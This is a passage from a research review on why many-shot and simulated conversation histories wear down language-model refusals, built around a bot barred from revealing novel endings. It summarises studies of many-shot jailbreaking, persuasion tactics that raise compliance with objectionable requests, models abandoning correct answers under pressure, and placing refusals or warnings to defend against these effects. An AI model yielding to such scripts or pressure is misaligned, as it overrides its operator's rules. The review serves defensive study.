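Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages, and they note that it fits these better than it fits the raw data. The averages of Sturgeon and colleagues also hide large differences between famous and obscure figures. The model took on the personas of the more famous figures in 80 to 100 per cent of its replies and those of the more obscure ones in none, so few individual figures had a rate near the average of 50 per cent at 32 answers.

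Researchers could settle the question by lengthening one script by one exchange at a time and recording the probability of the behaviour after each. A steady climb within a single script would mean the model is accumulating evidence. A sudden jump at an unpredictable point, with flat stretches on either side, would favour a version of accommodation in which several answers establish a practice before the model accepts it. The flat stretches would be stronger evidence than the jump, because the belief model also allows rapid change near the crossing point.

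### Newer and larger models

The persona experiments also tested newer models than the original many-shot study did. Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models. Persona adoption followed an S-shaped curve and passed 50 per cent after 3 to 10 biographical facts. These facts were harmless in themselves, and the models had no rule against giving such answers, so the figures are not estimates of how many examples it takes to overcome a refusal.

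Within a family of models, larger models seem to learn faster from examples, as Anil and colleagues found with Claude 2.0. In a study by Bigelow and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B began to match the tested traits after only a few examples, while the 8-billion-parameter version often needed more. In Arora and colleagues' artificial setting, models with more layers generally changed their behaviour more with each example, and models with one or two layers did not learn from the examples at all.

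Across model families, size does not reliably predict how easily a model is influenced. Berczi and colleagues compared three open models on the same historical figure. Llama 3.3 70B was the most easily influenced, with a crossing point near 6 facts and almost complete adoption by 15. Qwen3 Next 80B was second, and GPT-OSS 120B, the largest, was the most resistant. The models come from different companies, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the prior that each company's training produced. Susceptibility also depends on the character, since GPT-4.1 took on the Terminator after one example but was in some respects more resistant than Llama to the historical figure.

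Berczi and colleagues saw essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples when the examples were facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or archaic birds. They suggest that examples change a model's persona only when a coherent character, familiar from its training data, would explain them. A measurement by Sturgeon and colleagues is consistent with this. They used a probe that scores how strongly a model internally represents a statement as true. After the model was given facts about one figure, falsehoods the figure would have believed scored higher than falsehoods the figure would have rejected. Neutral facts of the same length did not produce this pattern, and neither did a shuffled mix of facts about several figures.

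A chatbot that cheerfully spoils novels is an easy character to imagine, so the publisher's bot could infer that character from the script. If the script's answers revealed some endings, withheld some and invented others, with no recognisable pattern, the script should have less effect than its length would suggest.

### What "belief" means here

Bigelow and colleagues measure the probability of an answer and call the log odds a belief, but a model could reach the same probability by playing along. A reader trying to replicate Berczi and colleagues' work put 15 of the biographical answers into a single user message, and Llama 3.3 70B's output included a comment that the user seemed to be piecing together somebody's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen such comments too, and that personas induced by examples are largely role-play.

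The scripted answers might be evidence about what kind of speaker the bot is, or about what the reader wants the bot to pretend to be. Both would produce a rising curve, but different things would stop it. If the model has inferred the wrong character for itself, reminding it what it is should change its behavior. The same reminder would add no information if the model has correctly inferred what the reader wants, because its mistake is then giving that wish more weight than the publisher's instructions.

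Berczi, Kim and colleagues found in *Personascope* that a model can speak fully as a persona without any change in its behaviour. The identity questions in the persona experiments mostly measure how a model speaks, while a refusal is part of how it behaves. The publisher's bot might therefore pick up the chatty manner of its scripted counterpart and still refuse to reveal the ending.

The experiments behind the belief model differ from the publisher's case in other ways too. A trait question has two possible answers, while a bot can refuse, hint at the ending, offer a summary that leaves the ending out, or make up an ending. Most of the models were small, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form to save computing power. Most importantly, Bigelow and colleagues gave each example its own user and assistant turns, with role tags. Their curves describe a model reading what looks like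 a real conversation. A script inside one message might start from a different *b* or gain less from each answer.

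## Persuasion: how arguments in the context change stated beliefs

*Persuasion* works by giving reasons. For example, a reader who tells the bot that every review of the mystery already names the murderer is trying to persuade it. The reader's script is instead a *demonstration*, a pattern of replies that the model can continue. It contains no argument that endings should be public, and the scripted bot never explains why it gives them away.

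A demonstration gains force from the number of its examples and how well they fit one pattern, because each example is evidence about how to reply. An argument should gain force from its quality and the trustworthiness of whoever makes it, and repeating it should add little. The persuasion explanation can still apply to a script without arguments if the model reads the script as an implied claim that this bot reveals endings. The bot would then have to decide whether to believe the reader, who has an obvious motive for making that claim.

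### Asking the same question before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far a long context changes a model's answers. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again. To record its *stated belief*, they had it choose between two opposing statements. They also had it rate its agreement from 0 to 100, and choose an action or a software tool that implied a stance, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which stance each action reflected.

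In the talking tasks, two models from different families discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, and the researchers ran each pairing three times. Either each model argued its own side, or one tried to persuade the other with a technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated belief in 54.7 per cent of cases, compared with 72.7 per cent when the other model used facts to persuade it.

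In the reading task, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, half of them conservative and half progressive, and answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 27.2 per cent of cases, the most of any model. When the models did their own web research, their answers changed less, probably because research software mostly collects short excerpts and summaries.

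The two headline figures come from different models doing different tasks with different questions, so they don't show that talking is twice as powerful as reading, or that GPT-5 is twice as easily swayed as Grok 4. The researchers also chose safety questions on which the paired models disagreed, and a model's view may be less firm on such questions. Four models did both tasks, so the tasks can at least be compared within each of those models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model changed its answer or action.

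| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: action | Reading: stated belief | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

All four models changed their stated beliefs more often after debating than after reading. GPT-5 did so four times as often, and Claude about a third more often. The two tasks used different questions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of debating. Isolating it would require each model to debate and read about the same questions. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had just asked the same question twice, given how much replies vary between runs.

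These shifts also don't measure how easily refusals weaken. On each safety question, one model had accepted the request and the other had refused it, so a model could change its position in either direction. Geng and colleagues note that Claude's refusals often convinced the other model that a request might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes may have been towards refusing.

The models' actions changed along with their stated beliefs, but not by the same amount. After debates, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its actions, while Claude changed its actions more often than its stated beliefs. Under persuasion, both models' stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. The persuasion technique had a statistically significant effect on the two models' stated beliefs but not on their actions. These results are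 totals, so they do not show whether a model that changed its stated belief on a particular question also acted differently on that question.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether the reading task involved persuasion. The researchers found the sentences in each text that were closest in meaning to a survey question and blanked out between 10 and 200 of them. On a small set of questions and conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90 per cent of its answers. If the text had persuaded Grok by argument, removing the most relevant sentences should have weakened the effect. Perhaps Grok picked up a general political outlook from the text and answered accordingly, which would be closer to demonstration. But the ten most relevant sentences on their own changed 77 per cent of Grok's answers, so the evidence is mixed.

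### Allowing for the speaker's motives

If the script works as testimony, a sensible listener would consider why the reader wrote it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a rational listener who does this. In their formula, a speaker values a listener's action *a* according to

*R*(joint) = *λ* · *R*(listener) + (1 − *λ*) · *R*(speaker),

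where the two terms on the right are what each party gains from the action, and *λ* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The rational listener works backwards from a recommendation to its likely cause. A selfish adviser on commission would recommend a product whether it was good or bad, so the recommendation reveals almost nothing about its quality. The same reasoning applies to the reader's script.

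The researchers described advisers in finance, property and medicine, varying how close each was to the listener and how much each stood to gain. They asked models how trustworthy each adviser was, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended option was likely to be. They calculated what a rational listener with the same views on trust and incentives would conclude about the option. The answers of four large models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated with the rational listener's at 0.79 to 0.91.

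Reasoning models did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. When DeepSeek-R1 advised a user instead of deciding for itself, its score fell to −0.14, meaning that it did not take motives into account in a sensible way.

In the next test, the researchers gave three of the large models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. All three did badly, with correlations below 0.2 and several close to zero. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to 0.31 at best. Even with the reminder, the models generally did worse on the longest transcripts than on the shortest.

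The reader's message is more like the adverts than the short descriptions of advisers, because it is long and doesn't state the reader's motive, although a person would guess it at once. Newer models may do better than these old ones, but the results make it plausible that a bot that can allow for a stated motive would overlook an unstated one.

Another of the experiments suggests that the form of a script might also matter. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image, then saw another player's estimate, labelled either as advice or as an answer they had secretly observed. Both models moved further towards the observed answer than towards the advice, as people do, because nobody had offered it to influence them. The reader's script is written deliberately, but it looks like a record of somebody else's conversation. A model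 might therefore trust it more than a plain statement from the reader, though Wu and colleagues did not test scripts.

### Social pressure and prior commitment

Much of what people call persuasion involves no argument about the matter at hand. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, including deference to authority, scarcity and consistency with earlier commitments. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini for things it normally refuses, with or without using one of the principles in the request. Overall, using a principle raised compliance from 33 to 72 per cent.

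The same group now calls that study preliminary. In a follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations with three newer reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion raised compliance, including partial help, from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The researchers chose requests that the models sometimes granted and sometimes refused, so the starting rate does not represent refusals in general. The effect of each principle also depended heavily on its wording, and they warn against ranking the seven principles.

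Commitment is the persuasion principle closest to a simulated conversation. People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a related larger one, apparently because they want to be consistent. In the commitment condition, the model had already granted an easier request of the same kind. It then complied with the harder request 83 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent without the earlier exchange. This is a 5.5-fold increase in the odds of compliance.

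However, the earlier exchange is also a shot, meaning an example in the prompt that the model can imitate. The model may comply again because it has committed itself, or because it is continuing the pattern set by that one example. The control that Meincke and colleagues give as an illustration has no earlier exchange, so it cannot separate the two explanations. A better control would show the model a different assistant granting the easier request. The pattern would be the same, but the model would have made no commitment, unless it mistook the other assistant's words for its own.

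Even if consistency fully explained the result, that explanation would apply to the reader's script only if invented compliance had the same effect as real compliance.

*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance "plummets" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic. They also said that a model was more likely to do something if told that a survey of people favoured it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. Neither survey gives a model much reason to grant a request its developer wants it to refuse. The difference between the two surveys' effects fits the researchers' suggestion that models have learned from human text how people respond to social cues.

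### Whether better reasons work better

If a model weighs arguments, good ones should persuade it more than bad ones. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. After a model answered, a simulated user proposed a different answer that another model had given.

When the user gave only the rival answer and asked the model to assess it, the model switched 24.1 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 43.3 per cent when the user added half of the other model's reasoning and 56.1 per cent when the user added all of it. The quality of the reasoning mattered as well as its length. A separate model scored the arguments out of 25 in 319 of the full-reasoning cases. On average, the user's argument scored 0.9 points higher than the tested model's own when the tested model switched, and 2.6 points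 lower when it kept its answer.

A brief, confident assertion with no reasoning still changed the model's answer 84.5 per cent of the time. The comparison with the more formal challenges is not quite fair, because only those asked the model to take its earlier analysis into account. But a model that mainly weighed reasons would do that without being told.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, compared different kinds of appeal with plain repetition of the wrong answer. Over three rounds, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abandoned a correct answer 32 per cent of the time on average after repetition and 41 per cent after appeals that cited evidence. Seven small open models did so 76 per cent of the time after repetition and 74 per cent after evidence, so the supposed evidence made them no more likely to change their answer. The first message had the most effect. In long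 simulated histories, however, later examples can still have large effects.

Models may also struggle to judge an argument's strength when asked directly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) asked models to rate arguments that earlier studies of people had classed as strong or weak, and most models' ratings did not reliably match those classes.

None of these three studies tested refusals. Tan and colleagues did include safety questions, on which models gave up correct answers less often than on factual ones (52 against 79 per cent), but these too were multiple-choice. The publisher could run the missing test by giving the bot a strong reason, a weak reason of the same length, or no reason. A strong one might be that the publisher has since printed the ending on its own website, and a weak one that the reader dislikes suspense. The total effect then splits into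 two parts:

P(strong) − P(none) = [P(strong) − P(weak)] + [P(weak) − P(none)],

where each P is the chance that the bot reveals the ending. The first bracket measures the effect of having a better reason, and the second the effect of having any reason at all. If the first were close to zero and the second large, the message would not be persuading the bot in the ordinary sense. The bot would be responding to something else about it, such as its tone or the mere presence of a justification.

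### When belief and compliance come apart

Someone who defends the persuasion explanation can reply that such a result would apply only to what the bot does. Good reasons might still change what it says is true, while its refusals depend on something else.

There is some evidence for such a division inside models. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. We therefore can't tell from a change in the refusal rate alone which of the two has changed.

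*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares refusal with moral judgement in small open models. In OLMo-3-7B, the direction in the model's activations for refusing was almost unrelated to the one for judging something wrong, with a similarity of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical. Erasing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on the test requests from 25 per cent to zero but barely changed the model's score for moral judgement (0.73 versus 0.75). When Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the model's moral representation from one request to another, refusal responded mainly to the part that represents harm, while moral judgement depended on much more of the representation.

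In a model like this, an argument could change the stated moral view without affecting refusals, and a weak argument could lower refusals by making a request register as less harmful. But the copying experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and results differed in other models. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on moral content more broadly, and GPT-OSS-20B's own written reasoning could change whether it refused.

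The reply preserves the claim that models can be persuaded, but it weakens persuasion as an explanation of how the script works. If refusals don't depend on stated beliefs, changing the bot's beliefs would not by itself weaken its refusals. The evidence also may not apply to the publisher's bot, which withholds endings because it was instructed to, not because they are harmful. Persuasion would be the better explanation if a strong reason changed both what the bot says about its rules and whether it reveals the ending, and a weak reason changed neither.

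## Whether written turns act like turns that took place

The same five exchanges about novels can reach the publisher's bot in three ways. In the *live* version, a reader asks about five novels one at a time and the bot answers each one. In the *tagged* version, a developer supplies the exchanges through the programming interface, with each answer under an assistant tag. In the *pasted* version, a reader pastes all five exchanges into a single message. Even if every word is the same, the explanations lead to different predictions about how the bot will respond to the question about the new mystery.

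### What each explanation predicts

Grounding theory requires acceptance, which happens only in the live version, so a model that behaved as the theory describes would be influenced by the live answers and ignore the others. Footing depends on who the model takes to be speaking, so tagged answers should influence the model as much as live ones. Pasted answers should have less influence unless the model mistakes them for its own. If in-context learning is responsible, the content and number of the examples matter most, and all three versions should have similar effects.

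| Explanation | Live | Tagged | Pasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Strong effect | Little or none | Little or none |
| Footing | Strong effect | Strong effect | Weaker, unless the model takes the lines for its own |
| In-context learning | Strong effect | Strong effect | Nearly as strong |

(Presupposition predicts little difference, since the final question is always the same. Persuasion predicts a weaker effect for the pasted version if the model considers who wrote it and why.)

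The common-ground prediction fails before anyone runs an experiment, because live and tagged versions with identical tokens must produce the same distribution of replies.

Real interaction still produces different text from a simulated conversation. A user who gets a confusing answer rephrases the question, and the bot's real answers are in its own style. These differences are in the model's input. Tests still need to show whether a model's own earlier replies influence it more than other text does, and whether an exchange has less influence when it moves from tagged turns into a user's message. None of the studies below compares a real exchange, an invented one in tagged turns, and one written into a user's message, but several provide evidence on one of these questions.

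### One message or several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same information either all at once or a piece at a time, with another model playing the user. The 600 tasks included writing code, querying databases, summarising documents and solving word problems. In the multi-turn version of one word problem, the user first asks how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight, and only in later turns says how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

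Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the information came over several turns. When the researchers listed the same information in pieces in a single message, models kept 95.1 per cent of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a task over just two turns made performance much less reliable.

The researchers also tried repeating the information with two models on four of the six kinds of task. The table gives average scores out of 100.

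| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| List of pieces, one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One new piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |

When the last turn restated everything, GPT-4o had all the information in the list but scored 14.3 points lower than with the list alone. The earlier conversation was still affecting its answer. Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the drop to the model's own replies. Models tend to attempt a full answer too early, guess the missing details, and then rely on those wrong answers after the user supplies the right details.

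This supports the footing explanation's claim that a model's earlier words influence what it does next. But it doesn't show that the words have to be the model's own, because the researchers didn't replace them with somebody else's. The early turns also lacked information the model needed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of taking turns.

The drop may not carry over to the publisher's bot either. Each question about a novel is self-contained, and Laban and Hayashi report that tests built from such turns make models look better at conversation than they are. They did not test whether models became more or less likely to refuse.

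### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Removing a model's replies measures their influence more directly. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used the multi-turn maths problems from Laban and Hayashi's study. They replaced each earlier assistant reply with a short placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered.

The researchers also looked for mistakes that spread from one reply to the next in 150 real conversations. Another model checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 104 in which something had wrongly carried over from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or a setting from a different piece of code. The three most common kinds of mistake made up 96 of these cases. When the researchers replaced the earlier assistant turns in those cases with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 reply again, all 96 mistakes disappeared.

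That result is less surprising than it sounds, since a mistake can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there. The researchers had also selected replies that went wrong, some of which might have been right on a second attempt anyway. The test does rule out conversation length as the main cause.

In one reply from this test, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". The filler was random encyclopedia passages or computer code, so it would not have read like an assistant's answer. The model still treated it as its own, presumably because it appeared in the assistant's turns. This is a useful counterexample to the role-probe experiments, in which style mattered more than tags, but it is a single reply that the researchers noticed while spot-checking.

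Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested newer models and measured the effect of earlier replies on a larger scale. They first repeated the comparison between one message and several turns. Spreading the information over several turns lowered scores, which range from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5. The drop was between 0.193 and 0.224 for the other three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. So the problem persists in newer models, though it seems to be smaller.

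The researchers then replayed 2,973 conversations. They kept the user's messages, changed every earlier assistant reply to the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. In a subset of 264 conversations, the score rose about as much when they used the word once (0.069) as when they repeated it to match the length of the original reply (0.068).

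The gain of 0.027 is about a seventh of the average loss from spreading a task over turns, which was 0.186. Earlier replies may matter more than this small gain suggests, because removing them can do harm as well as good. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where the model's earlier work was probably useful. On tasks with a simple pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals will be due to chance. Li and colleagues took 60 cases where replacing a single reply had seemed to have an especially large effect and repeated each replacement twice. Only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

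In Clark's terms, "Acknowledged" is a sign of acceptance, but here the model never gave that sign. If models relied on real acceptance, they should have done worse with invented acknowledgements than with their own replies, which at least showed how they had understood the user. On average, they did slightly better with the invented ones. This is only weak evidence against the common-ground explanation, because the researchers kept the user's messages fixed and, as they point out, a real user might have written something else after a different reply. Grounding theory is mostly about that kind of adjustment, which the experiment leaves out.

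### Refusals after earlier turns

All those results concern how well models do a task. There is less evidence on refusals, and it suggests that extra turns alone make a fairly small difference.

Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether their results on tools depended on testing a single exchange by comparing them with a separate test, in which the same eight models worked through each harmful task over as many steps as it took. Refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points between the tests. Four models refused more often over several steps, and four refused less often. Nearly half of the total difference came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate rose from 7.5% to 31.6%. The other seven models differed by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Models also tended to refuse the same requests in both tests, with a correlation of 0.817.

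The researchers warn that the comparison was not controlled, because the prompt format and the available tools also differed. The turns were steps in which a model used tools, not exchanges with a user. In the longer test, they counted a refusal only if the task ended in one, so a model could have carried out some steps before refusing. If any did, a model's own earlier compliance does not always commit it to continuing, which counts against the footing explanation.

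In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for Llama-3.1-8B by comparing harmful requests that it refused with harmful requests that it granted. They then checked whether the model's activations at the end of a new request pointed towards refusal on average across its layers. The activations pointed towards refusal for 93.0 per cent of 200 harmful requests presented alone, and for 89.5 per cent when one harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply came first.

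The difference is seven requests out of 200, and six of those came from one of the two sets of 100. The percentages are not refusal rates, since a model can refuse when the signal is inactive or comply when it is active. The earlier exchange was also harmless. If a reader first asks the publisher's bot who wrote a novel, the bot's answer is not an example of revealing an ending. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having a previous turn, and provides little evidence about the effect of a previous turn in which the model broke a rule.

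The best evidence that conversation itself matters comes from *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. For each request, the researchers listed the harmless information that would satisfy the user. The models supplied between 25.1 and 72.1 per cent of that information when the user stated the purpose in the first message, and between 37.0 and 75.2 per cent when the user clarified it over several turns. Thirteen of the 14 models did better over several turns.

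However, the score for a conversation counts anything the model supplied in any of its replies, so a longer conversation gives it more chances to supply something. The wording differed too. In another set of conversations, the simulated users kept talking but never clarified their purpose. Although the models had several replies, all 14 supplied less than when a single message stated the purpose, so what the user said evidently mattered more than the number of turns.

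### Changing the speaker labels

The strongest evidence about simulated histories comes from the 2024 study of many-shot prompts by Anil and colleagues. Relabelling the speakers changed how strongly models tended to comply at the start, but not how quickly they learned from further examples. This favours in-context learning as the explanation. If the effect depended on the model treating the answers as its own, labels that made this less likely should also have reduced the effect of each further answer.

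Footing may still help to explain the starting level, and a change in that level can matter a good deal. In the power law that describes these curves, *C* sets the height and *k* the rate. Leaving aside the floor, the number of examples needed to bring the average negative log-probability down to a value *v* is

*n* = (*C* / *v*)^(1/*k*).

Suppose a change of labels raises *C* from 3 to 4 while *k* stays at 0.5. The model then needs (4/3)², or about 1.8, times as many examples to reach the same value of *v*. The labels would still have an effect however long the script became, even though the rate of learning was the same.

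A defender of footing could also reply that the labels may not have changed which speaker the model attributed the answers to, because the answers might have sounded like the assistant's under any label.

### A test of all three versions

The missing experiment would use the same wording in the live, tagged and pasted versions, and would test a harmless rule like the publisher's. Researchers could invent a set of novels and put their plots in the bot's instructions, so that the bot always had the endings and could not have learned them in training.

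The live version is hard to run because a bot that obeys the ban will not give the earlier answers. The researchers could instead allow endings at first and add the ban to the instructions just before the final question. The last input would then contain both the ban and answers that the bot really gave. For the tagged version, they would send the same instructions, questions and answers in a fresh request. For the pasted version, they would keep the instructions in place and move the earlier exchanges into the user's final message, with plain speaker names instead of tags.

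The live and tagged versions should give the same results apart from random variation. If they don't, the setup is faulty, for example because a block of hidden reasoning appears in only one version. The informative comparison is between the tagged and pasted versions.

Placing a long dialogue in a user's message might change how often the bot refuses even if nobody in the dialogue reveals anything. Each version therefore needs a control of similar length in which the bot discusses the settings of the novels and not their endings. For each version *v*, the effect of the revealed endings is

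*E*(*v*) = P(reveals the new ending | earlier endings, *v*) − P(reveals the new ending | earlier settings, *v*).

If *E*(pasted) is about the same as *E*(tagged), the effect comes mostly from the content, as in-context learning predicts. If *E*(pasted) is much smaller, the effect also depends on how the model treats the source. The speaker names could also have an effect, which the researchers could check by adding the same names to the tagged turns.

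The test should also vary the number of earlier exchanges, because results at a single length can't separate a lower starting point from slower learning. If pasting lowers only *b*, the starting point in the belief model, the gap between the tagged and pasted curves will stay constant on the log-odds scale as the script grows, which would match the relabelling result. If pasting lowers *g*, the weight of the examples, the gap will widen with each exchange, as footing predicts if the model gives less weight to lines it attributes to the user.

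Small differences would take many runs to detect. Researchers need about 385 independent conversations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 50 per cent rate from a 40 per cent rate at the usual significance level. They need about 1,560 in each group to distinguish 50 per cent from 45 per cent. The novels and the wording should vary between conversations, because a thousand replies to one script would mainly show how the bot responds to that script.

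Even this design would not test common ground fairly, because the model is never told that the live exchange took place. The researchers could add a line to the instructions in the tagged version, saying in half of the conversations that the bot gave the earlier answers itself and in the other half that a developer wrote them as samples. To keep both statements true, a developer would have to write the second set of answers, which the researchers would match to the bot's own in style and length. They would also need to swap or omit the line in some runs to separate its effect from that of any remaining differences in the answers. If the bot revealed far more endings when told that the exchange was real, the result would support common ground in a way that none of the present studies does, although footing predicts the same result. To separate the two explanations, another version of the line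 could say that the bot gave the answers to a different reader. The words would still be the bot's own, but the current reader would have no agreement with it to rely on.

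## What restores refusals: objections, counter-examples and training

Each explanation implies a different way to get the publisher's bot to keep endings secret again. If the problem is false common ground, the bot should confirm that the earlier exchange took place before building on it. If the problem is presupposition, somebody should object, because accommodation happens only when nobody does. If the problem is footing, the scripted lines should be marked as the reader's. If the problem is in-context learning, the remedy is examples of the bot declining, or training that lowers its prior odds of revealing anything. The expected effect of a longer script once the remedy is in place also differs between explanations.

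| Explanation | Remedy | Effect of a longer script after the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Confirm that the exchange happened | None |
| Presupposition | Object once, explicitly | None |
| Footing | Mark who wrote the lines | Little |
| In-context learning | Add refusals, or lower the prior odds | Still wears the refusal down, but from further away |

(Persuasion predicts that a good reason for the ban should help more than a poor one.)

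A remedy that restores refusals gives only indirect evidence of why they weakened, because most remedies change several things at once. For example, a sentence that objects to the simulated conversation is also an instruction, and it may be the last text before the model's reply.

### The "Hey, wait a minute" test

Linguists use objections to find out what a sentence presupposes. If someone says that Mary has stopped smoking, a listener can naturally reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that Mary smoked." It would be odd to reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that she had stopped", because that is what the speaker was telling them. Listeners use the phrase to respond to a background assumption instead of the main point.

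Whether language models respond to this signal is the subject of an experiment by Kim and Misra (2026), in *Hey, wait a minute*. They used 300 English sentences with an aside between commas, such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" The main point is that the librarian is famous. For each sentence, the researchers:

1. split it into two simple sentences, one about pasta and one about fame;
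2. had the model write replies to each and kept the ten most probable;
3. put the original sentence back together;
4. compared how probable the model found each reply as a response to the whole sentence.

This gave 100 pairs of replies per sentence. The model's preference for the main point is

(number of pairs in which *s*(reply about the main point) > *s*(reply about the aside)) / 100,

where *s* is the average log-probability per token. A score of 0.5 means no preference. The model wrote the replies itself, so the result didn't depend on which replies the researchers happened to think of. As a control, they used sentences like "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", which have no aside. A model that simply favoured whatever came last would treat both kinds of sentence alike.

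Kim and Misra tested Llama-3-8B and four smaller Qwen2.5 models, each with and without training to follow instructions. All ten favored replies about the main point, more strongly for sentences with an aside than for the controls. The researchers then started the replies with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute". "Hey, wait a minute" weakened the preference for the main point, but only for sentences with an aside, as the linguists' test predicts. It can reverse the preference in people, but it did not do so in the models. Training to follow instructions strengthened the original preference but did not make the models more responsive to "Hey, wait a minute".

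A model like these would probably keep returning to the novel's ending even after a cue to question whether it is allowed to reveal that ending. But an aside between commas is not quite a presupposition, the models are small and from 2024, and no reply in the experiment broke a rule.

The cue has a larger effect on false claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested an intervention proposed by Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, in which the model continues a reply that begins with "Wait a minute". Users asked for search terms or academic papers, and many of their requests contained a false statement. In English and four other languages, the opening could make models challenge false statements more often. In English, some models did so as often as when a user asked directly whether the statement was true. They also challenged some true statements.

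Like the earlier studies of false presuppositions, this one concerns facts and not permissions.

### A warning and twenty refusals

In 2024, Anil and colleagues compared two defences, counter-examples and an objection, by giving Claude 2.0 scripts of up to 205 examples. The counter-examples were 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, placed before the script. The objection was a warning before the script and a shorter one after the final question. Both warnings said that the question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model should answer only if this fitted its principles. The table shows how often the longest script succeeded on requests related to deception.

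| Defence | Success rate of the script |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals in front | 54% |
| Warnings in front and behind | 2% |

The result seems to favour the presupposition explanation, which predicts that an objection should stop accommodation however often the script repeats the presupposition. The warnings worked at every script length tested, while the refusals, which only added more examples, barely helped.

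In-context learning predicts much the same result, however, because there were only 20 refusals against 205 examples of compliance. In the earlier example, a discreet bot reveals an ending 10 per cent of the time and an indiscreet one 95 per cent of the time. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the bot is discreet by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and each revealed ending divides them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Twenty refusals would therefore cancel about 26 revealed endings, leaving 179 uncancelled. A fair test would use equal numbers of each, although Anil and colleagues point out that a defence that has to grow with the attack would be impractical.

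The warnings' success is also consistent with in-context learning, because a direct instruction can change the prior odds. In the persona experiments, one line in the system prompt had more effect than 32 biographical answers. The warnings were general calls for care and did not deny anything the script presupposed, as "Hey, wait a minute, who said I could do that?" would have.

The defences also differed in placement, as all the refusals came before the script, while one of the warnings came after it, close to where the model began its reply. A later experiment suggests that placement matters a great deal. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took scripts of 32 examples, added one harmful request followed by a refusal, and varied the position of that pair. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one of their two sets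 of requests.

| Position of the one refusal | Success rate of the script |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% |
| Before the script | 58.0% |
| In the middle of the script | 42.5% |
| After the final question | 4.2% |

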